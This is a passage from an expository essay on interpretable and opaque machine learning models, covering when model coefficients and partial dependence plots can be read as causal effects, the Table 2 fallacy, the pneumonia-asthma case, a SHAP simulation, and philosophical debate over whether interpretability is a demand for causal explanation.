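Even if anyone can probe an opaque model in these ways, an interpretable model can still be useful. The loan formula, for example, gives the result for any applicant with a few lines of arithmetic, so it can answer questions about what would have happened with different inputs. Moraffah and colleagues hold that traditional interpretable models can't answer questions about what would have happened in other circumstances, which is true when the question is what the model would have learned from different data.

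The main advantage of reading a model is that it shows how the model treats inputs nobody has tried. A model with 40 yes-or-no features has about 1.1 trillion possible inputs, and testing them all at 1,000 a second would take about 35 years. If the model contains a special rule that applies to one input in a million, testing 10,000 random inputs has only a 1% chance of finding it. In a small decision tree, anyone who read all the paths would see the rule.

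Knowing a model's form also makes each query more informative. A competitor who knows that the loan formula is a logistic regression with three features needs only four suitable queries to copy it. If the model could be any function, those queries would reveal only its outputs for those four applicants.

Probing a model by changing its inputs can give a correct explanation that still misses the most important fact. Watson and Floridi imagine a bank that lends only to people who are white or wealthy. It refuses a poor Black woman and tells her the reason was her finances. Changing the wealth input would confirm this, because a wealthy applicant would have got the loan. Changing the race input would also have got her the loan, but she would have to think to ask about race. The bank's rule is so short that anyone who could read it would notice both conditions.

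Reading the model also makes the dispute over attribution less important. Someone who can see that the score is x₁, and knows that x₂ always equals x₁, knows everything the two versions summarise. They can answer both the engineer and the auditor without deciding how to divide the credit between x₁ and x₂.

An opaque model has a complete description too, but people can't use it. Watson and Floridi imagine explaining an image classifier by writing out its formula, with about a hundred layers of a million parameters each. The formula would be perfectly accurate, but a reader would still have to run the program to find out how it classifies another picture.

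Programs can also prove some facts about opaque models that hold for every possible input, such as which feature values guarantee a particular prediction from a boosted ensemble. These methods have been too slow for large neural networks, so analysts have mostly had to rely on the inputs they thought to try.

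## When a model's features can be read as causes

In the loan formula, owing $100 less lowers a cardholder's log odds of default by 0.574. Actually paying off $100 may not reduce the risk by that much, because people with large balances may differ from people with small ones in other ways that affect default. A coefficient or curve can be a good estimate of a real effect, but only under conditions that nobody can check by reading the model alone.

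### Which features belong in the model

Suppose an analyst wants to know how much the outcome would change, on average, if someone set one feature to a different value. The feature's coefficient or curve estimates this effect if three conditions hold:

1. The model includes the confounders.
2. The model leaves out mediators, and also common effects (variables that the feature and the outcome both influence).
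3. The model has the right form, so that it doesn't, for example, fit a straight line to a relationship that bends.

The flu model without age broke the first condition, so it gave vaccination a positive coefficient. Allison (2014), in *Prediction vs. Causation in Regression Analysis*, points out that a missing variable can invalidate a causal conclusion but matters much less for prediction. If a clinic doesn't know its patients' ages, vaccination is a useful sign of old age, and a formula that only has to predict flu should include vaccination.

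If a model's coefficients are to be read as causal effects, the model should leave out mediators, which are the variables through which a cause acts. Salty food makes people drink more by making them thirsty, so salt may have a coefficient of zero in a model of drinking that includes thirst. Including a common effect of two variables can also mislead. In the brain sensor example, the first sensor picks up both the brain signal and the heartbeat, and the second picks up the heartbeat. When a model uses both sensors to predict the signal, the heartbeat sensor gets a weight of −1, although the heartbeat doesn't affect the signal.

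The model must have the right functional form for the confounders as well as for the feature of interest. If flu is most common among infants and old people, a straight line for age misses much of the pattern, and the vaccination coefficient will still include part of the effect of age.

If the outcome causes a feature, that feature can't be read as a cause of the outcome, whatever other features the model includes. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, give the example of a student whose grade depends on hours of study. A teacher can fit a formula that estimates the hours from the grade, and it may predict well, but giving the student more points won't change how long the student studied.

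Whether a model's features can be read as causes doesn't depend on whether the model is interpretable. The statistician Leo Breiman complained that people draw false conclusions from the coefficients of simple models. Bonvini, Mishler and Kennedy (2021), in *Comment on "Statistical Modeling"*, reply that people can misread the importance scores of opaque models in the same way, though they admit that they haven't checked how common this is. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists examples from published papers, including the claim that one feature is more important than another "for the underlying phenomenon".

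### The Table 2 fallacy

Many medical papers describe their participants in Table 1 and list the coefficients of a regression in Table 2. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, warn that this layout encourages readers to treat every coefficient as the same kind of effect. Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of a stroke within ten years. They assume these causes:

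- Age affects smoking, HIV infection and stroke.
- Smoking affects HIV infection and stroke.
- HIV infection affects stroke.

Age and smoking are confounders for the effect of HIV, so a regression that estimates this effect has to include them. But HIV is a mediator for the effect of smoking, and both HIV and smoking are mediators for the effect of age. A regression uses the same features to estimate all its coefficients, so no single regression gives the total effects of all three variables.

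Some invented and exaggerated numbers show the difference. Suppose HIV adds 5 percentage points to the risk of stroke. Smoking adds 2 points directly and makes HIV infection 20 points more likely, so its total effect is 2 + 0.20 × 5 = 3. Ten years of age add 1 point directly, make smoking 10 points more likely and, apart from smoking, make HIV infection 4 points more likely. The total effect of ten years is 1 + 0.10 × 3 + 0.04 × 5 = 1.5. Linear models of the risk would give:

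| | Coefficient with all three features | Total effect | Features that give the total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | 5 | 5 | HIV, smoking, age |
| Smoking | 2 | 3 | smoking, age |
| Age, per ten years | 1 | 1.5 | age |

The coefficients of 2 and 1 are correct, but they are direct effects, which leave out any effect that passes through the other features. An official who wants to know how many strokes an anti-smoking campaign would prevent needs the total effect, which is 3. The direct effect of age is hard even to imagine, because it describes people who grow older while someone holds their smoking and HIV status fixed.

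The secondary coefficients can also be wrong when the main one is right. Suppose that stressful jobs make people smoke more and also raise the risk of stroke, and that the study didn't record jobs. The HIV coefficient is still correct, because jobs are related to HIV only through smoking, which is in the model. The smoking coefficient is too high, because it includes some of the harm done by stress. The age coefficient is too low, because age and stress both lead to smoking. Among people who smoke the same amount, the younger ones therefore tend to have more stressful jobs, and the added risk of stroke hides part of the effect of age.

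Something like this may have happened in a study of deaths from COVID-19 among 17 million people, which put risk factors from age to existing illnesses into one regression. Current smokers appeared to be at lower risk than people who had never smoked. Tennant's slides, *Table 2 Fallacy*, suggest that diabetes is a common effect of smoking and some unrecorded factor, so that adjusting for diabetes distorts the smoking coefficient. The regression also included heart disease, cancer and stroke, all of which smoking can cause. The study's authors warned against a causal reading. According to *Lost without a cause*, readers and sometimes the authors interpreted the coefficients causally anyway, and governments adopted policies that may have put vulnerable people at greater risk.

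The mistake is still common in some fields. *The use of race and ethnicity in air pollution epidemiology*, a 2026 review, examined 65 studies of differences in pollution exposure and found that 18 reported or interpreted coefficients other than the main one.

Westreich and Greenland recommend reporting only the main effect, or fitting a separate model for each variable whose total effect matters. They also warn that wanting one simple number per table row can discourage researchers from using flexible curves or machine learning, which lack simple coefficients but may adjust for confounders better. If they do, a more readable model estimates the main effect less accurately.

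The loan formula has the same problem as the stroke regression. Student status probably affects balance. That makes it a confounder for the effect of balance, and makes balance a mediator for the effect of student status. The student coefficient of −0.6468 is at best a direct effect. It compares students with non-students who owe the same amount, so it leaves out the effect of any debt that people run up because they are students.

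### Partial dependence as adjustment

The same conditions apply to curves, including partial dependence plots. If g is the model and cᵢ stands for the other features of case i, the height of the plot at x is the average prediction with the feature set to x:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(x, c_i)$$

Zhao and Hastie noticed that this is the same calculation as the backdoor adjustment of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the theory of causal graphs. The earlier calculation for hosing the ground used Pearl's formula. For an average outcome, it is

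$$E[Y \mid do(X = x)] = \sum_c E[Y \mid x, c]\,P(c)$$

If the model's prediction g(x, c) is the true average outcome for cases with those features, the plot estimates the effect of the intervention. Like marginal attribution, the plot averages over the other features as they occur in the whole data set, rather than only among cases where X is already x.

The two formulas agree only if the other features meet Pearl's backdoor criterion, which has two parts:

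- None of the other features is an effect of X, direct or indirect.
- Together they block every backdoor path. This is a path that connects X to the outcome and starts with an arrow pointing into X, whichever way its other arrows point.

Including a feature in the model blocks a path if the feature is a common cause on the path or a link in a chain of causes. A collider blocks a path as long as the model leaves out both the collider and its effects. In the stroke example, one path runs from HIV back to smoking, back to job stress and forward to stroke, and including smoking blocks it. Another runs from HIV back to age, forward to smoking, back to job stress and forward to stroke. Smoking is a collider on this second path, so including smoking alone would open the path, but including age as well keeps it blocked.

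In the wet-ground example, a model that includes today's weather gives a flat plot, at 32% for both wet and dry ground, implying that hosing the ground has no effect on tomorrow's rain. Without today's weather, the plot rises from 22% for dry ground to 52% for wet. Both models can be accurate given their inputs, and each plot accurately describes its model.

For an additive model, the partial dependence plot of a feature is just the feature's own curve, moved up or down by a constant. Reading that curve as a causal effect therefore requires the backdoor criterion, just as it does for an opaque model's plot. Zhao and Hastie used these plots on three kinds of opaque model, all fitted to house prices in 506 areas of Boston. To estimate the effect of air pollution, they assumed that pollution affects none of the other features and that those features block every backdoor path. In the plots, prices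 hardly changed with pollution until it reached a fairly high level, and then they dropped. A linear formula would have spread this drop evenly over the whole range. They leave open whether the drop is causal, and say that their assumptions are subjective judgements.

Distance from the city's employment centres fails the first part of the criterion because location can affect other features in the data, such as the crime rate. Houses farther out cost more on average, and Zhao and Hastie take this as the total effect, reasoning that nothing else in the data is likely to determine location. The model's curves slope the other way, so a planner who read them as the total effect would get the direction wrong. When two areas are alike in every other recorded respect, people seem willing to pay more for the one closer to the employment centres, though the difference is substantial only very close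 in.

The plot also depends on the model being right about combinations that are rare in the data, such as wet ground on a fair day. Hooker and Mentch's work on shuffled features showed that models can be very unreliable for such combinations. Zhao and Hastie conclude that the plots can suggest causal hypotheses but shouldn't replace a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

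### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a mid-1990s project that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. Another program learned readable rules, one of which gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death. Logistic regression learned the same pattern as a negative coefficient. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned it too, but couldn't read them to check.

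In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's data sets, which covered 14,199 patients, and fitted an additive model with extra terms for pairs of features. The model showed the asthma pattern again. Later accounts sometimes merge the two studies. Zhao and Hastie, for example, describe the rule-learning program as part of the 2015 work.

The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. Caruana (2017) adds in *Transparent ML* that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

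Suppose that 10% of patients without asthma die. Asthma adds 5 percentage points to the risk, and intensive care takes 12 points off the risk of a patient with asthma. If every patient with asthma gets intensive care and nobody else does, their risk is

$$10\% + 5\% - 12\% = 3\%$$

Asthma directly raises the risk by 5 points and lowers it by 12 points through the mediator, intensive care, so a linear model of the risk would give asthma a coefficient of −7 points.

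If there are no confounders, the coefficient of −7 meets all three conditions. It is then the total effect of asthma under the hospitals' existing practice, and an insurer could use it to forecast deaths as long as that practice continued. Caruana (2022) describes the original pneumonia model as correct for actuarial use but in need of repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

The admission decision changes a patient's care but not their asthma, so the hospital needs to know each patient's risk without intensive care, which is 15% for patients with asthma and 10% for others. If the hospital used the model to choose whom to send home, it would start with the patients who have asthma, and 150 out of every 1,000 of them would die instead of 30.

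Adding intensive care as a feature wouldn't solve the problem in this example. The patients with asthma are exactly the patients who get intensive care, so the two features are identical. Coefficients of +5 for asthma and −12 for intensive care fit the data just as well as −7 and 0. If doctors sometimes made exceptions, the data could separate the two effects, provided the exceptional patients were otherwise similar to the rest.

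Readable models let the researchers see the pattern and trace it to a single rule or coefficient. They could correct the logistic regression by changing one number. They also knew ways to remove the pattern from the neural networks, such as retraining them without asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because similar patterns might go unnoticed.

The 2015 model supported that worry. It also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because they too received earlier or more aggressive care. The 1990s project had missed both patterns. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference summary, the earlier program had learned no rules about chest pain.

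None of the model's 46 features recorded intensive care, so nobody could have learned from the model why it gave patients with asthma a lower risk. People who knew how hospitals treat asthma supplied the reason, and they also needed medical knowledge to see that anything was wrong. The model gave patients with cancer a higher risk, which Caruana and colleagues accepted because it made medical sense. Reviewers would probably also accept a harmful pattern that looked just as sensible.

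Some patterns remained unexplained even after experts had read the model. The predicted risk jumped at about age 67, and Caruana and colleagues suggested that retirement might have changed people's activity or health insurance. They couldn't rule out chance or an unrecorded variable, and they say that the model is based on correlation.

The size of the repair also has to come from outside the data. Deleting the asthma term would give patients with asthma about the same predicted risk as everyone else, roughly 10% in the example, but the hospital needs the figure of 15%. Someone would have to choose how much to raise the term instead. Retraining the model without the asthma feature might not remove the pattern, because the model could learn part of it from wheezing, which is also in the data.

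### A simulation of subscription renewals

Nobody knows the true effects in the hospital data, but a simulation can supply them. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in the documentation of the SHAP software, simulated 10,000 customers deciding whether to renew a subscription. They fitted a boosted ensemble to eight features and compared the SHAP values with the true effect of setting each feature. The model had no access to two variables that influenced the outcome: how much each customer needed the product, and how many bugs they had run into. The results for five of the features were:

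| Feature | Effect suggested by SHAP | True effect | Source of the error | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | positive | positive | no error | none needed |
| Advertising | positive | none | recorded confounders | double machine learning |
| Sales calls | positive but too small | positive | mediators in the model | leave the mediators out |
| Discount | negative | slightly positive | hidden confounder | new data |
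| Bugs reported | positive | none | hidden confounders | new data |

SHAP correctly estimated the economy's effect on renewal because the simulation made the economy independent of everything else that affects renewal. Dillon and colleagues say that few features are this independent in practice, unless a company has run experiments.

The company spent more on advertising to heavy users and to customers with a recent upgrade, and both groups were more likely to renew anyway. Advertising spending therefore combined two real causes of renewal, heavy use and a recent upgrade, in one number. The ensemble used that number because its settings favoured simple models. Mistaking advertising for a cause of renewal is more dangerous than the error about bugs, because many managers would believe that advertising works, while none would add bugs to a product to please customers.

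Both confounders were in the data, so Dillon and colleagues could correct the estimate with double machine learning. The method has three steps:

1. Train a model to predict advertising from the possible confounders, and subtract its predictions from the real spending.
2. Train a second model to predict renewal from the same confounders, and subtract its predictions from the real renewals.
3. Test whether what is left of advertising predicts what is left of renewal.

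If T̃ and Ỹ are the two remainders, the simplest version of the last step estimates the effect as

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i \tilde T_i \tilde Y_i}{\sum_i \tilde T_i^2}$$

Suppose the first model uses a customer's usage and upgrades to predict $50 of advertising, but the company spends $60. The extra $10 is unrelated to the confounders, so if advertising works, customers who received more advertising than predicted should renew more often than the second model predicts. The method found no evidence that they did (p = 0.85).

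An interpretable model would probably have made the same mistake about advertising. In the simulation's code, the benefit of a recent upgrade falls steeply and then levels off, adding 2.8 to the log odds of renewal right after the upgrade, 0.9 at time 2 and 0.1 at time 20. A logistic regression with a straight line for this feature would underestimate renewals just after an upgrade. Advertising jumps at that point, so its coefficient would make up some of the difference. This error would occur even with the confounders in the model, because the model has the wrong functional form.

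Sales calls have the opposite problem, because the model contains too many features. Each call adds 0.035 to the log odds of renewal directly, 0.105 by adding to the customer's interactions with the company, and about 0.126 by increasing the customer's need for the product. A model that includes interactions attributes much of this effect to them. Dillon and colleagues recommend leaving interactions out, but their code fits a model to sales calls alone. This is safer here because usage, discounts and bug reports all depend on need, which sales calls increase, so they also carry part of the effect. Sales calls have no confounders in the simulation, so the model needs no other features. With real data, salespeople might mainly call promising customers, and the analyst would have to adjust for that.

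No method can recover the effect of discounts from these data, because nobody recorded how much each customer needs the product. The sales force gives larger discounts to customers who need it less. A customer whose need is one standard deviation below average gets a discount of about 30%, compared with 18% for a customer one standard deviation above. The larger discount adds about 0.04 to the log odds of renewal, while the lower need subtracts about 2.5. Customers with large discounts therefore renew less often, although the discounts help a little. Double machine learning also estimated a large negative effect, because it can't adjust for an unrecorded variable.

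Bug reports are misleading for a similar reason. Customers who need the product more renew more often, but they also use it more, run into more bugs and report a larger share of them.

To find these effects, the company would have to measure need or give out discounts at random. Partly random variation can also be enough. For example, if only customers above a certain revenue qualify for a discount, the company can compare those just above the cutoff with those just below it.

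### Choosing what to adjust for

Dillon and colleagues knew the causal graph because they wrote the simulation. Analysts working with real data can see that two features overlap, but often can't tell whether one is a confounder or a mediator for the other. Dillon and colleagues suggest that adjusting for a feature is generally safer when in doubt, because unnecessary adjustment tends to hide real effects, while missing adjustment tends to create false ones. But adjusting for a common effect can create false effects too, as it did with the heartbeat sensor. The advice is reasonable for features whose values were settled before the cause of interest, although some of those can still be colliders.

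Flaxman and colleagues tried to avoid the need for a graph. They trained a neural network, FADO, to estimate the effect of intervening on each feature in a new table of data. Its training data were artificial data sets from 11 families of systems with known effects. On new systems with linear effects and no hidden confounders, its estimates correlated at 0.95 with the true effects, compared with 0.62 for estimates based on each feature's correlation with the outcome. With hidden confounders, the figures were 0.74 and 0.60.

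They also showed that when several systems could have produced the same table, the best answer such a network can give is the average of their effects, weighted by how common each system was in its training. For example, if two systems fit a table equally well and were equally common, but the effect is 1 in one and 0 in the other, the network would answer 0.5. That is wrong in both cases, and more rows of data would not improve it. The answer still depends on assumptions about causes, but these are made in choosing the training systems, where a doctor or sales manager would find them harder to question than an arrow in a graph.

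## Whether the demand for interpretability is a demand for causal explanation

People who ask for an interpretable model seldom mention causes, but Watson argues that they are still asking about them, because every attempt to interpret a model is a causal inquiry. If Watson is right, a bank that gives a list of coefficients to a customer who asks "why" must also say what would have changed the result.

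### Watson's argument

Watson imagines a patient called Jack, whom an accurate model diagnoses with a rare disease. Jack has no outward symptoms, and the treatment is potentially dangerous. He and his doctor ask the company behind the software why the model made this diagnosis, and the company tells them to accept it because the model is very accurate. Most people would find that answer unsatisfactory. Watson's account of what it lacks has three premises:

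1. To ask for an interpretation of a model is to ask why it gave this output and not another.
2. A good answer to that question meets the conditions for explanation set out by the philosopher James Woodward.
3. An answer that meets those conditions is causal.

The loan formula can illustrate Woodward's conditions. Suppose a bank refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 8%. It refuses a non-student who owes $1,500 and earns $40,000, for whom the formula gives 10.5%, and explains that the balance was too high. In plain words, the conditions are:

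- The explanation is at least roughly true. The applicant does owe $1,500, the bank did refuse, and its decisions do depend on balance in the way it says.
- According to the explanation, setting the balance to $1,500 leads to a refusal.
- The explanation correctly describes some change that would have led to a different result. With a balance of $1,400, the predicted risk would be 6.2% and the bank would accept.

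The company's reply to Jack fails the last condition because it mentions no change that would have led to a different diagnosis. If his doctor entered a lower heart rate and the diagnosis disappeared, Jack and his doctor would have an answer that meets all three conditions.

### Requests that do not ask why

Some of the aims Lipton found in the literature don't fit the first premise. A doctor who wants to see similar past cases is asking for information about other patients, and a manager who wants confidence in a model's accuracy is asking for test results. Simulatability is an ability, and a nurse who can add up a fall-risk score by hand has it even if she never wonders why a patient scored 13 and not 5.

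Räz's account of what makes linear models and small trees understandable is a harder case, because it concerns a person's grasp of the whole function. Watson allows for global explanations, which answer the question for every case in the data. But a clerk could have a correct explanation for each of the 10,000 cardholders and still not notice that $100 more debt adds the same amount to everyone's log odds. Someone who grasps the formula can produce all 10,000 explanations and answer questions about people outside the data.

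In a review of the philosophical literature, *Philosophy of science at sea*, Beisbart and Räz (2022) suggest that interpretability may be about understanding a subject as a whole, which includes answering other kinds of question as well as "why". Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, goes further and separates understanding from explanation. People can learn how something works from an analogy, an example or a simplified model that is false in places. On the traditional view, however, an explanation has to be true, and Páez doubts that anyone can find out how an opaque model actually reached a decision.

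Páez doubts this partly because developers introduce randomness when they select data and train a network. That reason is weaker than it looks. A finished network usually gives the same output for the same inputs, so an analyst can learn facts about it by changing the inputs. Páez is more convincing about the audience. A parole officer will not become a computer scientist, and may learn more from a simplified account that is wrong in rare cases than from a correct one.

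A person may also want to know what the parts of a model stand for. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the example of a causal graph in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which wets the pavement and makes it slippery. Replacing the labels with random strings leaves the calculations unchanged, but a reader can no longer tell what the graph is about. The same graph could describe how the season affects a person's bedroom temperature and exercise, which both affect sleep and, through it, the next day's work. The post concludes that interpretation means linking a model's internal symbols to things outside it, and that a node labelled "tree" is no easier to check than a neuron in a network.

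This is a good argument against equating interpretability with causal content, since the graph with random labels keeps all its causal structure. The claim about neurons is too strong. A commenter on the post points out that five unlabelled parameters are easier to make sense of than 5,000. In a bank's data, there is also some reason to trust the labels, because somebody recorded each balance as a balance. But a label can still be wrong, as "age" was for some people in the census data that Kaur and colleagues gave to data scientists.

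The first premise therefore holds for only some requests for interpretability, including those that matter most to people like Jack, who want to know about one decision.

### Good answers that fail the conditions

The clinic that refers any patient with at least one of ten warning signs is a problem for the second premise. Suppose a patient has the third sign and the tenth. The tenth sign is a sufficient reason for the referral, and many patients would accept it as an answer. But the clinic would still have referred the patient without the tenth sign, because of the third. An explanation that mentions only the tenth sign therefore fails Woodward's last condition, while one that mentions both signs meets it.

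The better answer depends on what the patient wants to know. One sign is enough for a patient who wonders whether the referral was justified, but a patient who hopes that treating the tenth sign will make the referral unnecessary needs to hear about both. Watson accepts that the same question can call for different answers in different contexts, and recommends that explanation methods let people ask follow-up questions. On that view, Woodward's conditions describe a complete answer, which many people don't need.

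Many explanations of opaque models don't meet the condition of being roughly true. For example, where a model's outputs curve sharply, the slope of the straight line that LIME fits depends on how wide an area the line covers. Watson cites a demonstration in which the same feature gets a positive, negative or zero weight for the same prediction. Popular methods usually don't report the range over which their line is accurate or how uncertain its slope is. These are faults in the methods and no reason to drop the condition, since an explanation isn't useful if its sign depends on an undisclosed setting.

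### Cause or arithmetic

A philosopher might object to the third premise on the grounds that a model's inputs mathematically determine its output but don't cause it. On this view, the loan formula gives log odds of −2.14 for this applicant in the same way that two and two make four, without the twos causing the four.

The objection holds for a formula on paper, but a bank's scoring system is a physical machine. The formula can be solved in either direction, so anyone given log odds of −2.14, an income of $40,000 and non-student status can calculate that the balance must be $1,500. In the machine, entering a different balance would change the score, but typing a different score over the one on the screen would leave the recorded balance at $1,500. Woodward's conditions concern what happens under such interventions, so they identify the direction in which the machine works.

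Accepting that the demand is for a causal explanation raises a further difficulty. According to Beisbart and Räz, the philosopher Adrian Erasmus and colleagues point out that a neural network can count as a causal network, so a causal explanation of any output already exists. It consists of all the network's weights and activations, and it is too complicated for anyone to understand. If people wanted only a causal explanation, they would have no complaint. Erasmus and colleagues use "interpretation" to mean making an existing explanation easier to understand. Beisbart and Räz consider that definition arbitrary, because computer scientists who work on interpretability usually don't have an explanation that they want to simplify. Under either definition, Jack needs a causal explanation that he can follow, and whether he can follow it depends on him as well as on the causes.

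So a modest version of Watson's thesis holds. A complete answer to why a working model gave a particular output is causal, but it is about the model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), an early version of the case against opaque models, Rudin specifies that "explanation" refers to how a model works, not how the world works, and calls the term misleading. Watson agrees that Jack may be asking either why the software says he has the disease or why he has it. A lower heart rate might change the diagnosis only because heart rate is a sign of some hidden biological process. In that case, lowering it with a drug would not change the disease.

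The evidence doesn't settle which reading is more common. The published papers listed in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treat a model's importance scores as facts about the world, but most participants' conclusions in the 2025 experiment by Rosenberger and colleagues only described the model's curves.

### Wanting interpretability for something else

In the slides *Prediction, Causation, and Interpretation in Social Science*, Watts traces the confusion to two meanings of "explanation". Social scientists almost always mean a causal explanation, which makes predictions that can turn out wrong. But they tend to judge explanations by whether they sound plausible, and a plausible story only has to make sense of an outcome that is already known. A story can therefore be plausible without predicting well, and vice versa.

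Watts sees two reasons to care about interpretability. Some people value it for its own sake, because they enjoy understanding things. That is a preference, so they can't be wrong about it. Others use it as a proxy for causation, or for whether a model will work on new cases. Watts calls this "wrong in principle and often wrong in practice" and recommends testing for those properties directly. Watts also suspects that people often give the second reason when the first is their real one.

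The evidence mostly supports Watts, since even a short linear formula can have large coefficients for features that don't cause the outcome. But direct tests aren't always possible. No hospital would randomly deny intensive care to pneumonia patients with asthma to see what happens, and in that case researchers got their first warning from reading the model. Reading a model is a poor way to establish that it has found a cause, but it can alert people to a pattern they shouldn't act on. Watts allows for something like this, and lists building intuition and refining hypotheses among the uses of interpretation.

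Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, makes a similar argument about decisions. People usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination, so treating its absence as the problem mistakes one possible solution for the problem itself. They can often pursue those ends without interpreting anything. Bin Tareaf and colleagues, for example, nearly closed the gap between how well an opaque model detected heart attacks in women and in men, without interpreting the model.

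Beisbart and Räz reply that interpretability might be useful in the way money is, as a means that is wise to have when you don't yet know what you will need. This is a fair reply for faults that nobody has thought of. Bin Tareaf and colleagues could correct the gap between the sexes because they had thought to measure it, but a bank that reads its model may find a rule it would never have thought to test. Once the bank has a definite end in mind, though, it should follow Krishnan's advice and ask what evidence that end requires.

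### Five requests compared

People with different ends need to know different things, and only some of these are causal:

| Request | What the person needs to know | Is it causal? | What it is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | what produced the faulty output | yes | the model and the software around it |
| Contesting a decision | which facts counted, and whether they should have | partly | the model, and the standard it ought to meet |
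| Advice to a rejected applicant | what to do to get a loan and be able to repay it | yes | the model and the world |
| Scientific discovery | what produces the outcome | usually | the world |
| Use in a new hospital | whether the predictions will stay accurate there | indirectly | the fit between the model and new patients |

Debugging fits Watson's thesis best. An engineer who finds that the loan system scores everyone as high-risk wants to know what to change to fix it, and doesn't need a theory of why people default. The cause might be a coefficient or a data feed that reports balances in cents, and intervening on either would show which.

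An applicant who contests a refusal may dispute a fact or a reason. If the bank's records wrongly show a past default, the applicant needs to know whether the decision would have been different without it, which is a causal question about the model. But if the record is correct and the bank also counted the applicant's postcode, a complete causal account of the score would not settle the main dispute, because the applicant's complaint is that postcodes should not count. Pedeferri (2021), summarising Krishnan's paper, compares giving a causal account of a network's output to describing one's neurons firing when asked for one's reasons. Beisbart and Räz likewise suggest that a legal right to an explanation is mainly a right to a justification, but they add that nobody can assess the reasons for a decision without some explanation of how it came about.

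A hospital that wants to adopt a model from elsewhere needs to know whether the model will predict well. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote argues that opacity is a problem in medicine insofar as it makes it harder to ensure that a model generalises, or harder for clinicians and machines to make good decisions together. The hospital can check whether the model generalises by running it on its own past patients. Suppose the hospital doesn't send pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, and 15% of them die, while the model predicts 3%. The hospital could find this gap in its records without knowing the cause. But the records wouldn't help if its care matched that of the hospital the model came from, and changed only when it began using the model to decide who gets intensive care. It would have no records from after that change when deciding whether to adopt the model, so it would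 have to reason about what produced the low death rate.

### Advice to a rejected applicant

The non-student who owes $1,500 has a predicted risk of 10.5% and needs to get it down to 8%. The formula shows two ways to do so. The applicant could reduce the balance by $53, or become a student. Both are correct explanations of the model, since either change would reverse the decision. Whether they are good advice depends on how the applicant carries them out:

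| What the applicant does | Predicted risk | Decision | Is the applicant more likely to repay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays off $53 from wages | 8.0% | accept | perhaps slightly |
| Moves $53 to another bank's card | 8.0% | accept | no |
| Enrols as a student, with the same balance | 5.8% | accept | unknown |
| Enrols as a student and borrows $200 for fees | 16.3% | refuse | probably not |

The problem in the last row is that features affect one another. The formula treats student status and balance as separate inputs, but enrolling costs money, and as little as $60 of extra debt would bring the applicant back above the cut-off. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera make the general point in *Algorithmic Recourse* (2021). A counterfactual explanation describes a different set of inputs, but a person can change inputs only by acting, and an action on one feature affects others. Good advice therefore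 needs a causal model of the applicant's circumstances as well as access to the lender's model. Side effects can also reduce the change an applicant needs to make. If a pay rise led the applicant to pay down the card, the rise might not have to be as large as the lender's model alone suggests.

Some methods let users rule out changes that they can't make, such as becoming younger. This prevents absurd advice, but users can still be told to move debt to another card, which changes the prediction without changing what they owe. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup distinguish acceptance from improvement in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse* (2023), and argue that advice should aim to improve the actual outcome that the model is used to predict.

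The difference affects the bank too. Suppose the formula was right about the risk of 1,000 people in this position, and each then moves $53 to another card. The bank now expects 80 of them to default, but about 105 will. If it notices and retrains the model, balance on its own card will become a weaker predictor, and customers who actually pay off their debts will see a smaller drop in their estimated risk.

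An applicant may care only about getting the loan, in which case a causal explanation of the model that also accounts for side effects is enough. But an applicant who gets the loan by moving debt around and then defaults is worse off than before. A lender that gives advice should therefore say whether it is advice on getting accepted or on becoming more able to repay. From the formula, the lender can learn only what leads to acceptance, and it could learn the same by searching through an opaque model's outputs.

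### Understanding the world through an opaque model

Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the limit on understanding is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it models. Scientists mostly want to learn about the world, but on this view that doesn't give them the strongest reason to insist on a model they can understand.

Sullivan's first example is a simple model by the economist Thomas Schelling, who placed two kinds of coin on a checkerboard to represent households of two races. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. After enough moves the board is segregated, even though a coin stays put when as few as 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. Anyone can follow this model completely, but at first it showed only how segregation could arise. Researchers took many years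 to find limited evidence that such preferences contribute to segregation in real cities, and knowing more about how the coins moved would not have provided that evidence.

Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

- One identifies skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance is good evidence of cancer, so the network can add to their understanding.
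- Another, called Deep Patient, predicts a range of diseases from medical records. It suggests correlations for researchers to investigate.
- A third guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Its makers took its success as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the link is so weak that the network explains nothing about the origins of sexual orientation.

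Sullivan concludes that opacity isn't the main obstacle to understanding, since the understanding differs even though the opacity is the same. Sullivan also argues that scientists often use tools whose workings they don't know. For example, a climate modeller whose program computes factorials (such as 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) doesn't need to know which procedure it uses.

In their reply, Räz and Beisbart reject the comparison with factorials. A factorial has a short definition that covers every whole number, so the modeller knows what the program computes. Nobody has such a definition for a network that classifies handwritten digits. Even if its images have only 28 by 28 pixels, each black or white, there are about 10²³⁶ possible images, and people have labelled only some tens of thousands of them. Users know that the network's output usually matches those labels, but not what rule it follows for other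 images.

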